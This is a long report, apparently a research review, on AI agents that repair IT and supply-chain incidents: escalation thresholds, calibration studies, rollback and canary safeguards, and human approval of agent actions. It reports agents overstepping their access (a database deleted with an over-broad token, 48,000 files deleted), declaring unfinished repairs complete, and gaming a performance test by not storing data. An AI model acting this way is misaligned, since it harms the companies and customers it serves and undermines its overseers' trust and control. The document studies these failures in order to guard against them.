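Dai and colleagues explain the need for separate limits by comparing two actions that might each have a 70% chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing a cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. In the threshold rule, these actions have the same p but very different values of F. The cache figures can't hold everywhere, though, because losing a cache overloaded the servers in the outages Palcuie described at Anthropic.

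In one test case, a payment service lost part of its network connection. The runbook prescribed a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for irreversibility, just above the limit of 0.55 for that situation, so the agent rejected it. It gradually closed the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

### What the test showed

The researchers tested the method on a train-booking application made up of 41 services. In 1,664 events, they injected faults of 11 types, such as an overloaded processor or a lost network connection. The agent could choose from 12 repair actions, though only four to six applied to any one type of fault.

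| Method | Resolved, including by people | False remediation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Dai and colleagues, fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Dai and colleagues, full method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The method had the lowest rate of false remediation and the highest success rate, but its successes included incidents that the agent escalated and a person resolved. The agent succeeded in only 66% of the incidents it handled itself if people resolved all the escalated ones, or 78% if people resolved 80% of them.

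The fall in false remediation is also hard to interpret, because Dai and colleagues don't say what the 11.2% is a share of. If it is a share of the agent's repairs, the agent was much safer than the runbook. If it is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6% of the agent's repairs were false remediations (11.2/63.5), only slightly below the runbook's 18.3%. In that case, the agent avoided mistakes mostly by acting less often.

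Comparing methods at the same escalation rate largely removes this problem. The researchers adjusted their method and four alternatives so that each escalated about 34% of decisions. Their method then had a false-remediation rate of 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the others, and resolved slightly more incidents. This is the best evidence that the method is better at choosing which cases to escalate. The improvement is modest, about a sixth to a quarter fewer false remediations. The comparison doesn't include the language model, so it doesn't show how well a simple gate on that model would have worked.

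The method exceeded its limit, ε. When the researchers set ε to 10%, they measured 11.2%. When they set it to 5%, they measured 7.8%, even though the agent escalated almost half of its decisions. They call the limit a "hard operational requirement" but later acknowledge that they can't formally guarantee it. A company that needs a rate below 5% would have to take its own measurements and set ε below 5%.

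The past incidents the agent learned from were also simulated. A program played the human operator and picked a random action a quarter of the time. Real engineers don't pick actions at random, so a company's own records would contain far fewer examples of what happens after a bad choice. An agent trained on those records would have to guess the effects of bad actions.

The result also depends on how accurate the diagnosis is. When the researchers replaced the true cause with a random one in 30% of incidents, false remediation rose to 15.1%. A 30% error rate is realistic, since even the best agent in SREGym misdiagnosed 27% of its runs. The test also counted an incident as resolved if the measurements recovered within 60 seconds, which is too short to reveal a repair that fails at the next restart.

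The method escalates less when the people on call are busy. At a load of 0.8 on the researchers' scale, it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for the version with a fixed threshold. The threshold rule justifies some of this reduction, because H is higher when an engineer is busy. But engineers are often busy because several things have broken at once, which is when a wrong repair can do the most harm. A company that uses such a method should check the false-remediation rate separately for busy times.

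### Can an agent estimate its own chances?

Dai and colleagues estimate the chance of success from similar past incidents. Asking the agent how confident it is would be easier, but to use its answer with a threshold, the answer has to be calibrated: repairs it rates as 80% likely to work should work about 80% of the time.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. After an agent wrote a patch, a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

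| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If the estimates were all too high by the same amount, a company could correct them by comparing past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this correction nearly eliminated the average error. But the estimates barely distinguished patches that worked from patches that failed. Given one of each, the reviewer scored the working patch higher 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for random guessing.

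A threshold is useful only if the agent can tell its likely successes from its likely failures. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time and can't tell them apart, its corrected estimate will be close to 35% for every repair. It would then escalate every incident at a threshold of 86% and act on every incident at 26%. The estimate would be accurate on average but wouldn't help decide which incidents to hand to a person.

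Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. It also seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell good patches from bad ones, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Asking an agent for its confidence during the work did not help much. Claude's confidence fell as it worked in 97% of tasks, and on average it fell slightly more when the patch later succeeded than when it failed. A company that called a person whenever confidence fell would do so on nearly every task.

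These were programming tasks with models that have since been replaced, so the exact figures will not carry over to today's repair agents. But other studies find the same bias. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were consistently overconfident under all three methods it tested. It suggests that confidence may be more useful for ranking cases from safer to riskier.

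Agents take many steps, which makes the problem worse. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent can be well calibrated at every step and still badly calibrated about the whole task. Suppose a repair takes ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the whole repair has a 60% chance of success. If they always happen together, the chance is 95%, and if they never do, it is 50%. The step-by-step figures are the same in all three cases, so the agent can't use them to work out whether the repair's chance of success is above the 86% threshold. In experiments with four models, Lin and colleagues also found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number.

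Models can learn the rule's arithmetic. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to decide questions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was. The accuracy at which a model switched from escalating to acting varied widely, even between related models. GPT-5 mini switched at about 53% and GPT-5 nano at about 91%. Telling GPT-5 mini that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%.

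A small model trained to write out the cost calculation made almost no mistakes. When the researchers stopped giving it the accuracy, it made up a figure, so its score fell to about 84%. A company can therefore teach an agent what errors and escalations cost, but still has to supply a trustworthy accuracy figure.

An agent may be able to learn from past results when it is likely to fail. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's confidence at each step on whether the whole task later succeeded, and reports that this gave a reliable early signal of the outcome. The method still needs to be tested on live repairs.

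### Doing nothing and stopping in time

Agents often find it hard to conclude that nothing is wrong. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta et al., 2026) tested three agents on trouble tickets for 72 healthy computer networks. The agents reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. In those cases, they usually disproved the complaint but kept looking until they found something harmless to blame. Only the agent with the 24% rate had extra playbooks for finding faults.

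The wording of the ticket mattered more than its tone. Agents did about as well with a confident but wrong complaint as with a technical one. When the writer was unsure and named no device or address, the agents found a nonexistent fault in 47% of answered runs. A company could reduce this risk by asking for those details before starting an agent. These agents only diagnosed faults, but an agent acting alone would have gone on to repair a healthy network. The test by Dai and colleagues can't show whether their method avoids this, because every event began with a fault.

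Agents also act too readily in security work. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulated attacks in which agents could isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. Four models took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of episodes. When they acted, they identified the real threat but also acted against harmless targets. They checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. This is a small test of older models by one researcher, and its scoring didn't penalise agents for missing an attack, so it can't show how much caution would be too much.

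An agent must also decide when a repair is finished. In Incident-Arena, which includes models from September 2026, Fu and colleagues examined 1,948 failed runs. In 756 of them (39%), the agent declared the incident over while the service was still outside its normal range. On tasks with several faults, agents declared 549 of 595 partial repairs complete. An agent acting alone would have closed those incidents without calling anyone.

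The agent carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of these runs passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered, for example while a backlog remained. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already fixed.

After finishing a repair, an agent should leave it alone, watch the service under real traffic, and call a person if the service doesn't recover, rather than simply wait longer. Agents that made no further changes after the correct repair passed 70% of the time, while those that kept changing things passed 53%. More reasoning barely helped. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the average cost more than doubled.

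### Checking evidence and counting past repairs

Since an agent's stated confidence is unreliable, a company can require it to meet a fixed standard of evidence instead. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only diagnosis agent with such a check. If a container keeps crashing, for example, the software rejects the agent's report until the agent has looked at both the container's state and its logs. The agent named the right cause in all ten test scenarios, but the six engineers interviewed for the study trusted its diagnoses more than its proposed fixes.

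A strict standard of evidence would also delay some correct diagnoses. In about 30% of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), GPT-5 found the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. Under the threshold rule, waiting for the rest of the evidence is worthwhile before restarting a database, but perhaps not before an action that is easy to undo.

A company can also count how often a repair has worked on a particular kind of incident. To be 95% sure that the true success rate is above 86%, it needs 20 successes in a row, or 31 successes in 32 attempts. For the 26% threshold, three successes in a row are enough. These figures hold only if the incidents are similar and independent, and somebody checked whether each repair lasted.

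Watching an agent's proposals for two to four weeks, as Microsoft suggests, may therefore be enough for a common fault with a reversible repair. But a company with two database failures a year would need ten years to see 20 of them, and its systems would have changed long before then. The agent should keep calling a person for faults this rare.

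## Which safeguards limit the damage of a wrong repair?

A wrong repair does less damage if the agent has few permissions, changes only a few machines at a time and can undo all its changes. Other software has to enforce these limits, because an agent that has misunderstood an incident will probably misjudge its own repair too. No safeguard can recall an email that has been sent or a lorry that has left. The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from small tests and design guides in IT.

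### Before the agent acts

An agent deleted PocketOS's database using a token that gave it far more access than its task required. A token limited to that task would have prevented the deletion, regardless of how the agent diagnosed the problem.

Credentials control which systems an agent can reach, and a closed list of actions controls what it can do there. Stratus, one of the agents in the SREGym tests, can also take only actions that can be reversed. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain that the software rejects any command it can't undo or replaces it with a reversible one. If the agent tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

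A permitted and reversible action can still affect too many systems at once. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a repair system for a large cloud network that estimates the blast radius of each action before taking it. The system checks which customers would suffer if the action failed, whether the network can temporarily do without the device, and whether other work in progress would add to the harm. The last check matters when two routers back each other up, because restarting either one is safe, but two agents that each restart one at the same time will cut the connection.

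Bilal and colleagues recommend a "verification wall", where separate software allows or denies every proposed change before it is made. Even a perfect check covers only the rules somebody wrote down, and it can pass a harmful change if its information about the system is out of date.

The agent can also try a repair without touching the live system. Where possible, Stratus does a dry run, in which Kubernetes reports errors in a command but changes nothing. A test on a copy of the system catches more problems, but Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that no such test can be conclusive. The test checks a change against written requirements in a model of the real environment, and both the requirements and the model are incomplete.

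In one example, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. Its new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values were predictable, so the program regenerated each one on request. Nobody had written down that the program must store what users give it, and the test values didn't resemble real ones.

Krentsel and colleagues add that more reviewing agents can't remove this risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. Rehearsing GitHub's 2018 failover on a copy of the system would have revealed the problem only if the copy had included the network delay between the two coasts.

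### While the repair is under way

Because a rehearsal can miss problems, engineers often apply a change to a few machines first, watch them, and then continue. This is a staged rollout, and the first group is the canary. If a change breaks a share p of all machines and the canary consists of n machines picked at random, the chance that at least one of them breaks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A repair might break 2% of machines, perhaps those with an older network card. If the agent first tries it on a canary group of 50 machines, there is a 64% chance that at least one will break. With 150 machines, the chance is 95%. In a fleet of 10,000, the repair would break 200 machines if the agent applied it everywhere at once, but only about three in a canary group of 150. Rarer faults need a larger group. If the repair breaks 0.2% of machines, the group needs about 1,500 machines for the same 95% chance.

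These figures are calculated, not measured in real rollouts, and they assume that somebody notices the broken machine. If 1% of machines normally fail each hour, a canary group of 150 machines will have at least one failure in 78% of hours even when the repair is harmless. The software therefore has to compare the canary group with similar machines that didn't get the repair.

A staged rollout misses faults that appear after the monitoring period ends. If a repair introduces a memory leak that takes six hours to crash a machine, 30 minutes of monitoring will not catch the crash, however many machines receive the repair first. A staged rollout also helps little when the repair changes something that every machine shares, such as a DNS entry.

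Rate and spending limits cap the damage when an agent repeats a mistake. A limit of three cancellations per order per day would have cut the daily loss from $12,000 to $1,500 for the two agents that kept booking and cancelling the same air freight. When the limit is reached, the software should call a planner, since a refusal could also block an unusual order that the factory needs.

A lock, which lets only one agent make changes at a time, prevents other conflicts. Stratus has one, and *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for systems with several agents, describes locks on shared resources. But a lock held for a few seconds wouldn't prevent the conflict between the two purchasing agents. The second would wait its turn and then cancel the shipment, because the official plan would still be out of date. The first agent would have to mark the order as part of an unfinished change, so that other agents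 leave it alone. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls this mark a semantic lock.

The same guide recommends rereading data just before changing it. This check would probably have stopped the delayed Enactor from restoring its old plan in the AWS outage of October 2025.

People need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Malik's system has circuit breakers that count failed repairs and lower the agent's autonomy for any type of incident where too many fail. If failures rise overall, they can limit the whole system to giving advice. Circuit breakers only work if something detects the failures. Stopping an agent halfway through a repair can also leave the system in a worse state than finishing would have, so the company needs a way to clean up after an interrupted repair.

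### How Stratus keeps or undoes a repair

Stratus treats each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. It measures how bad the system's state is with a single number, the severity:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees (such as a promised response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite. Each attempt then follows the same steps:

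1. The mitigation agent takes the lock, so that no other part of Stratus can change anything.
2. It records the current state and its severity, say 15.
3. It runs its planned commands, at most 20 of them. For each change, the software adds the previous state to a list.
4. It measures the severity again. If the system is up and the severity is 15 or lower, Stratus keeps the changes.
5. Otherwise, an undo agent works backwards through the list and restores each previous state.

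In the last step, Stratus undoes the agent's actions in reverse order. If the agent deleted a container and then edited a service's settings twice, Stratus reverses the second edit, then the first, and then restores the container.

The severity may rise during an attempted repair. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the agent moves work off a machine, and the severity rises from 12 to 18 before falling to 9, so Stratus keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so Stratus undoes the change, which returns the severity to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the severity after an attempt is never higher than it was at the start of the incident, a property they call transactional no-regression.

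Using GPT-4o, Stratus repaired nine of 13 AIOpsLab problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt. Failed repairs apparently left the system in a state that later attempts couldn't fix. The gap is wide, although this was a small test of an old model. With retries, runs averaged about 13.5 minutes, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt, and in production the outage would continue during that time.

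### Where the no-regression rule breaks down

The proof assumes that only one agent makes changes at a time, that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands. Stratus can easily enforce the command limit, but the other two assumptions are harder to guarantee.

The lock restricts only Stratus's own agents, so an engineer or a software release could still change the system during an attempt. The rule would then count the effects of other events as effects of the repair. For example, if traffic surges during a good repair, the severity may rise and Stratus will undo the repair.

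Exact undo works best for settings. Kubernetes keeps a description of the state each application should be in, so Stratus can save that description and restore it later. Data is harder to restore. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, in which case nothing is left to restore. Restoring an earlier state can also erase newer data, as it would have after GitHub's failover.

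Undo also can't reverse effects outside the system, such as an email sent to a hospital or a lorry that has left with the wrong goods. Chen and colleagues say that such effects may need a separate compensating action.

Even when all three assumptions hold, customers can suffer during an attempt. If a repair stops a service for ten minutes and then fails, the severity may be 15 both before and after, but customers have lost ten minutes of service. The limit of 20 commands doesn't help much, because a single command can take a long time.

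The rule also depends on its measure of severity, which doesn't include lost data. If an agent replaced a broken database with an empty one, the alerts might clear and the severity would fall. Stratus is supposed to block the deletion beforehand, but comparing the severity wouldn't reveal the loss. A temporary fix can also pass, as when Stratus solved eight ITBench problems just by restarting containers. Before it stops, Stratus checks that the alert has cleared, user requests succeed and all components are healthy, but none of these checks would show whether a fault will return.

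### When a change reaches ERP but not CRM

An agent repairing a supply chain can't rely on a single undo function, because the ERP and CRM systems usually keep separate records. The usual approach comes from *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which addressed long database transactions that can keep many short ones waiting. The paper proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either all the short transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for those that finished. Software designers now use the same method across separate systems.

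In the late-shipment example, suppose the supplier can fly in only 1,000 of the 1,800 missing parts, so some customers will have to wait. The agent has already recorded the ship's new arrival date, and now has four things to do:

| Step | Where | How to compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve parts for the hospital | ERP | Release the reservation |
| Change other customers' delivery dates | CRM | Restore the old dates |
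| Book the flight | Carrier | Cancel for a fee, if there is still time |
| Tell the customers | Email | Send a correction |

The first two steps are easy to reverse. Booking the flight is the point of no return, which Microsoft calls the pivot. After that, the agent should keep trying to send the emails until it succeeds, because canceling the flight would cost more than retrying the emails.

Suppose the second step fails after the ERP system has reserved the parts for the hospital. The CRM system would still show them as promised to other customers, and a salesperson who checks only that system could repeat the promise.

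The agent should try again first, since many such failures are brief. Retrying is safe only if repeating a command has no further effect. For example, the agent can safely repeat "Set the delivery date to day 25", but repeating "Delay the delivery by 12 days" could cause a 24-day delay if the CRM system applied the first command and failed only to confirm it. For the flight, the agent can send the same reference number with every attempt so that the carrier can recognise a repeated booking.

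If the CRM system keeps failing, it may not be necessary to undo everything. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* gives the example of a travel website that has booked three flights for a customer but can't get a hotel room. Offering another hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide. In the factory's case, a planner could tell the salespeople the new dates until the CRM system works again.

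If that isn't possible, the agent has to compensate by releasing the reservation. But it should not change the ship's arrival date back to day 10, because the ship really is late. Restoring every record to its earlier value could also overwrite changes other people have made since. Someone who knows the business therefore has to decide in advance how to reverse each step.

Compensation, which means undoing the completed steps of a failed repair, can fail too. Microsoft recommends that the software record each completed step and how to undo it, so that it can resume after an interruption and alert a person if it gets stuck. *SAFEFLOW* also maps which steps depend on which, so that a failure triggers a rollback or a new plan only for the steps it affects.

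The order of the steps determines how much damage a failure does. If the agent updates the ERP and CRM systems first, a failure wastes some staff time. If it books the flight first, a failure means the company must pay a $500 cancellation fee, or the full $6,000 for freight if the aircraft has already left. If it emails the customers first, some may buy elsewhere, which cost $20,000 in the earlier example, and a correction would not win all of them back. The website Enterprise Integration Patterns makes a similar point about a letter sent by mistake. The sender can phone and ask the customer to ignore it, but can't stop it from arriving.

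### Backups, and agents that clean up after themselves

When undo and compensation both fail, the company needs a backup. That backup is safe from an agent only if the agent can't access it with any credentials, including ones it might find on the machine, as the agent at PocketOS did.

Restoring from a backup is slow, as it was at GitHub, and loses any data added since the backup was made. A company that backs up once a night loses 12 hours of orders on average and up to 24.

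*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a way for agents to respond to incidents they have caused. After each step, the software selects the rules that apply to the tool the agent has just used. Each rule describes a harmful result in ordinary language, such as a sensitive file copied to an unprotected folder. The agent checks whether this has happened. If so, it follows the rule's instructions, such as deleting the copy, and abandons its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

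Researchers gave GPT-5 agents risky tasks in programming, a simulated household and a web browser. The programming agent caused 567 incidents in 25 categories and detected 542 of them (96%). Only 122 incidents were in categories where the researchers considered a repair possible, and the agent repaired them all. In the other 18 categories, which included deleting files, it could only write a rule for next time.

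A repair agent would probably do worse. Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the list of risks in the test, so the agent had been told what to look for. The agent also judges its own actions, so if it misunderstands the situation, it may misjudge the damage. None of the tests involved IT operations or supply chains. In an outage, abandoning the original task would leave the first fault unrepaired, so the software would also have to call a person.

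### An assurance contract for each level of autonomy

Bilal and colleagues combine many of these safeguards in what they call an operational assurance contract. This is a specification of everything that must be in place before an agent gets a given level of autonomy. They write it as

C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

T_k and G_k are the tools and gates for autonomy level k, as in the definition of authority. The contract adds R_k, the evidence the agent must collect; U_k, which covers rollout, rollback and record-keeping; and B_k, the budgets for time, cost and risk. The table summarises everything except the budgets.

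| Level | Tools | Evidence | Gates | Rollout and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search and summarise | Observations with their sources | Removal of private data, rate limits | No rollout; keeps a record |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries | Several explanations, checked for contradictions | Rules for stopping and escalating | No rollout; reports to a person |
| Planner with limited execution | Draft changes and make approved types of change | The exact change, its preconditions and its risk | Checks against policy and safety rules | Staged rollout, rollback plan, period of observation |
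| Closed-loop controller | Make changes continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring and proof of recovery | Strict limits on actions, automatic rollback, regular audits | Signed log of actions and rollbacks |

The agent's log shows whether the agent kept to the contract. The log must contain the required evidence, and every executed action must have passed its gates. The risk budget limits the probability that a change breaks a rule. Someone has to estimate that probability on a defined set of incidents, using a check independent of the agent.

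The contract is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is most useful for showing where evidence is missing. Only one of the survey's five planners has evidence from real operations, and the other four have evidence only from controlled tests. None of the survey's 13 operational systems was tested on the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. The evidence is therefore weakest for the agents with the most authority, which can do the most harm.

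CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, predicted that agents would detect and repair incidents fully autonomously this year. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found no published test that would support giving agents that much autonomy. Some companies may have better evidence that they haven't published.

### A claim of zero critical incidents

The strongest claim that these safeguards work in production comes from Malik's report of June 2026. For approved types of incident, his system repairs network faults at a major cloud provider without asking a person. It combines narrow permissions, blast-radius checks, rate limits, circuit breakers and automatic rollback. He reports "zero critical incidents", and says that every automatic rollback succeeded and that no action affected more than the software had predicted. He also reports the system resolves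 over 90% of incidents of well-understood types on its own.

The safety claim is hard to assess. The text reports a deployment of "multiple months" but doesn't give the number of incidents or repairs, or define "critical". The explanation of the claim is also narrower than the claim's wording suggests: the safeguards stopped all potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification", so an action that passed verification and then caused harm might not count against the claim.

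The second reason is that Malik doesn't say how often engineers caused critical incidents when they did the repairs, though he does say repairs now take minutes instead of hours. If engineers rarely caused any, zero incidents would be little improvement.

Third, Malik, the report's only author, works for Microsoft Azure Networking and describes no outside measurement. He does report that in up to 5% of cases the system repaired something that didn't need repair, though he says customers never noticed.

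A small sample of repairs can easily miss a rare event. If none of n independent repairs causes a critical incident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 repairs and 0.01% after 30,000. For a company that makes 10,000 repairs a month, a 1% rate would mean about 100 critical incidents a month, and a 0.01% rate would mean about one.

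## Who supervises the agent, and who answers for its mistakes?

An engineer or planner usually supervises a repair agent, and the company that runs the agent usually answers for its mistakes. In experiments with programming and everyday errands, people who approved one action after another often let harmful ones through, though this is indirect evidence about live repairs. The law is fairly clear about who must report an outage or honour an order, but courts have had little chance to apply it to agents that run on language models.

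### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its work, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer didn't know how to automate, and has to take over when something abnormal happens.

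To take over from an automated system, an operator needs to understand how the plant generally behaves and know what it is doing right now. People gain the general understanding through practice and lose it without practice. To learn the plant's current state, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator who only watches has less of both kinds of knowledge. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened.

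Suppose five engineers handle 200 incidents a year, or 40 each. If an agent starts resolving 90% of them, each engineer handles only four a year, all of them incidents the agent could not resolve. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

Her evidence comes from other industries. Bilal and colleagues class such research as "transferred" and keep it separate from evidence about operations agents. Software incidents support the first half of her argument. In the AWS outage of October 2025, for example, engineers had to end a congestive collapse for which AWS had no procedure. But the outage doesn't show that automation had weakened their skills, because the collapse might have been just as hard to end for engineers who had always worked by hand.

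For incident response, the claim about lost skill is still mostly a prediction. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, expects routine incidents to get shorter and complex ones much longer. A company that tracks only the average length of its incidents could miss this. For example, if 95 routine incidents take 30 minutes each and five complex ones take four hours each, the average is 40.5 minutes. If agents cut the routine ones to five minutes but the complex ones double to eight hours, the average still falls to about 29 minutes.

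Kalache argues that reading an agent's explanation of a repair is no substitute for doing one, and recommends simulators, which airlines use to keep pilots in practice for failures they may never meet in the air. He works for Rootly, which has helped build an incident simulator. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. She also suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. A company could do something similar by giving engineers every tenth routine incident and hiding the agent's diagnosis until they have made their own.

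### Why people approve dangerous commands

Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't reliably stop dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this safeguard. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

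Anthropic's automatic classifier, which checks commands in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). People blocked only six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). A human approver added almost nothing in this experiment, partly because people tended to miss the same commands as the classifier.

Anthropic sells the classifier and ran the study to justify making it the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits Bainbridge's point about attention. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

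In one experiment, people did better with fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as spending money or deleting something, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

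The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Its 35 members faced 245 and let 148 through, so they blocked about 40%. Based on the differences Yan reports, people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60%, and the model blocked about 54%. The rules failed mostly because people put off deciding. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", and when the software asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that got through.

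The 60% and the 13.6% aren't directly comparable because they come from different people doing different tasks. But more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Supervising a repair agent that usually works would be closer to what Anthropic's testers did.

Reports of damage also suggest that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched to a mode that approves everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as the name of a script, but not its effect on the files, and some reports had both problems. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping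 reviews under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, so it is weak evidence that an agent deserves more autonomy.

### Should the agent get the first call?

If people approve most things anyway, a company might let the agent respond first and call a person only when it gets stuck. Tane (2026) argues for this in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*. He says companies set their alarm thresholds to limit how often they wake engineers, whose time is expensive. An agent's time costs much less, so a company could investigate many more weak signals, such as a 3% rise in response times, before they turn into outages. The agent would dismiss false alarms, fix what it can, and page an engineer only for a new kind of problem, along with the evidence it has gathered.

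Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea, but he also answers part of Bainbridge's argument. Engineers learn little from an alarm that everyone dismisses without reading, so they lose little practice when an agent takes it over. He also suggests a cautious start, which is to give an agent read access, point it at the noisiest alarm and count for two weeks how often an engineer concludes anything that the agent didn't. That is a good test of triage for that alarm, but engineers would learn little from it about hard incidents, since the noisiest alarm is probably the one most often false.

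Tane wants most investigations to end with a proposed code change, which an engineer accepts or rejects. If many agents are running, that engineer could face the same stream of prompts that Anthropic's testers faced.

Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He accepts that agents will repair many incidents, but he worries about complex ones that an agent can't handle and tries to repair anyway. People would join the response only after several failed repairs had changed the system, and would have to work out which symptoms came from the original fault and which from the agent. They might even have to contend with agents that kept making changes.

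The two disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. Existing evidence supports Hochstein on this point, since agents in tests often declared incidents over too early and overestimated their chances of success. This evidence doesn't show how often such failures would grow into the kind of incident he describes. That also depends on the agent's permissions and whether its changes can be undone.

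News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't appear to contain a confirmed case of the scenario Hochstein predicts. Several large outages that November led to speculation about AI. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, and US aviation officials found no sign of an AI-related cause for a nationwide halt to flight departures, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* Microsoft's preliminary findings describe a software defect that went unnoticed from July until heavy traffic exposed it. As servers failed, an automatic response that didn't involve a language model moved traffic to the remaining ones. This spread the failure, and at the worst point over 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

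Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, links some of that month's outages to AI in a different way. IT teams were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and some patches caused failures. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent's own mistake, the deletion of about 48,000 live files while it was repairing a developer's software. No outage was under way, and the agent reported the damage itself. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

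The lack of a public case is only weak evidence against the prediction. Few companies let agents act alone in production, and a company that had such an incident might not publish the details.

Anthropic's practice falls somewhere between the two positions. Anthropic's *Claude on call* presents Claude as the first responder when the company's software builds and tests fail. In its opening example, about 44 tests had stopped running. A colleague messaged the engineer on call at 10 pm, and the engineer asked Claude, which traced the problem to a feature switched on that morning. The colleague still contacted a person first, and the fault was in testing software, where a wrong repair usually does less harm than in a service that customers use.

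### Three ways to supervise

A company can approve each action, supervise by exception, or review the agent's work afterwards. Supervising by exception means people see only the actions that rules, software or the agent itself flag.

| | Approve each action | Supervise by exception | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it takes | Grows with every action | Grows with the number of exceptions, plus time to set the rules | As much as the company chooses to spend |
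| What it can catch | A harmful action before it happens | Unusual or high-impact actions before they happen | Repeated mistakes, and repairs that didn't last |
| What it tends to miss | A rare danger among routine prompts | An action wrongly classed as safe | Any damage that is already irreversible |
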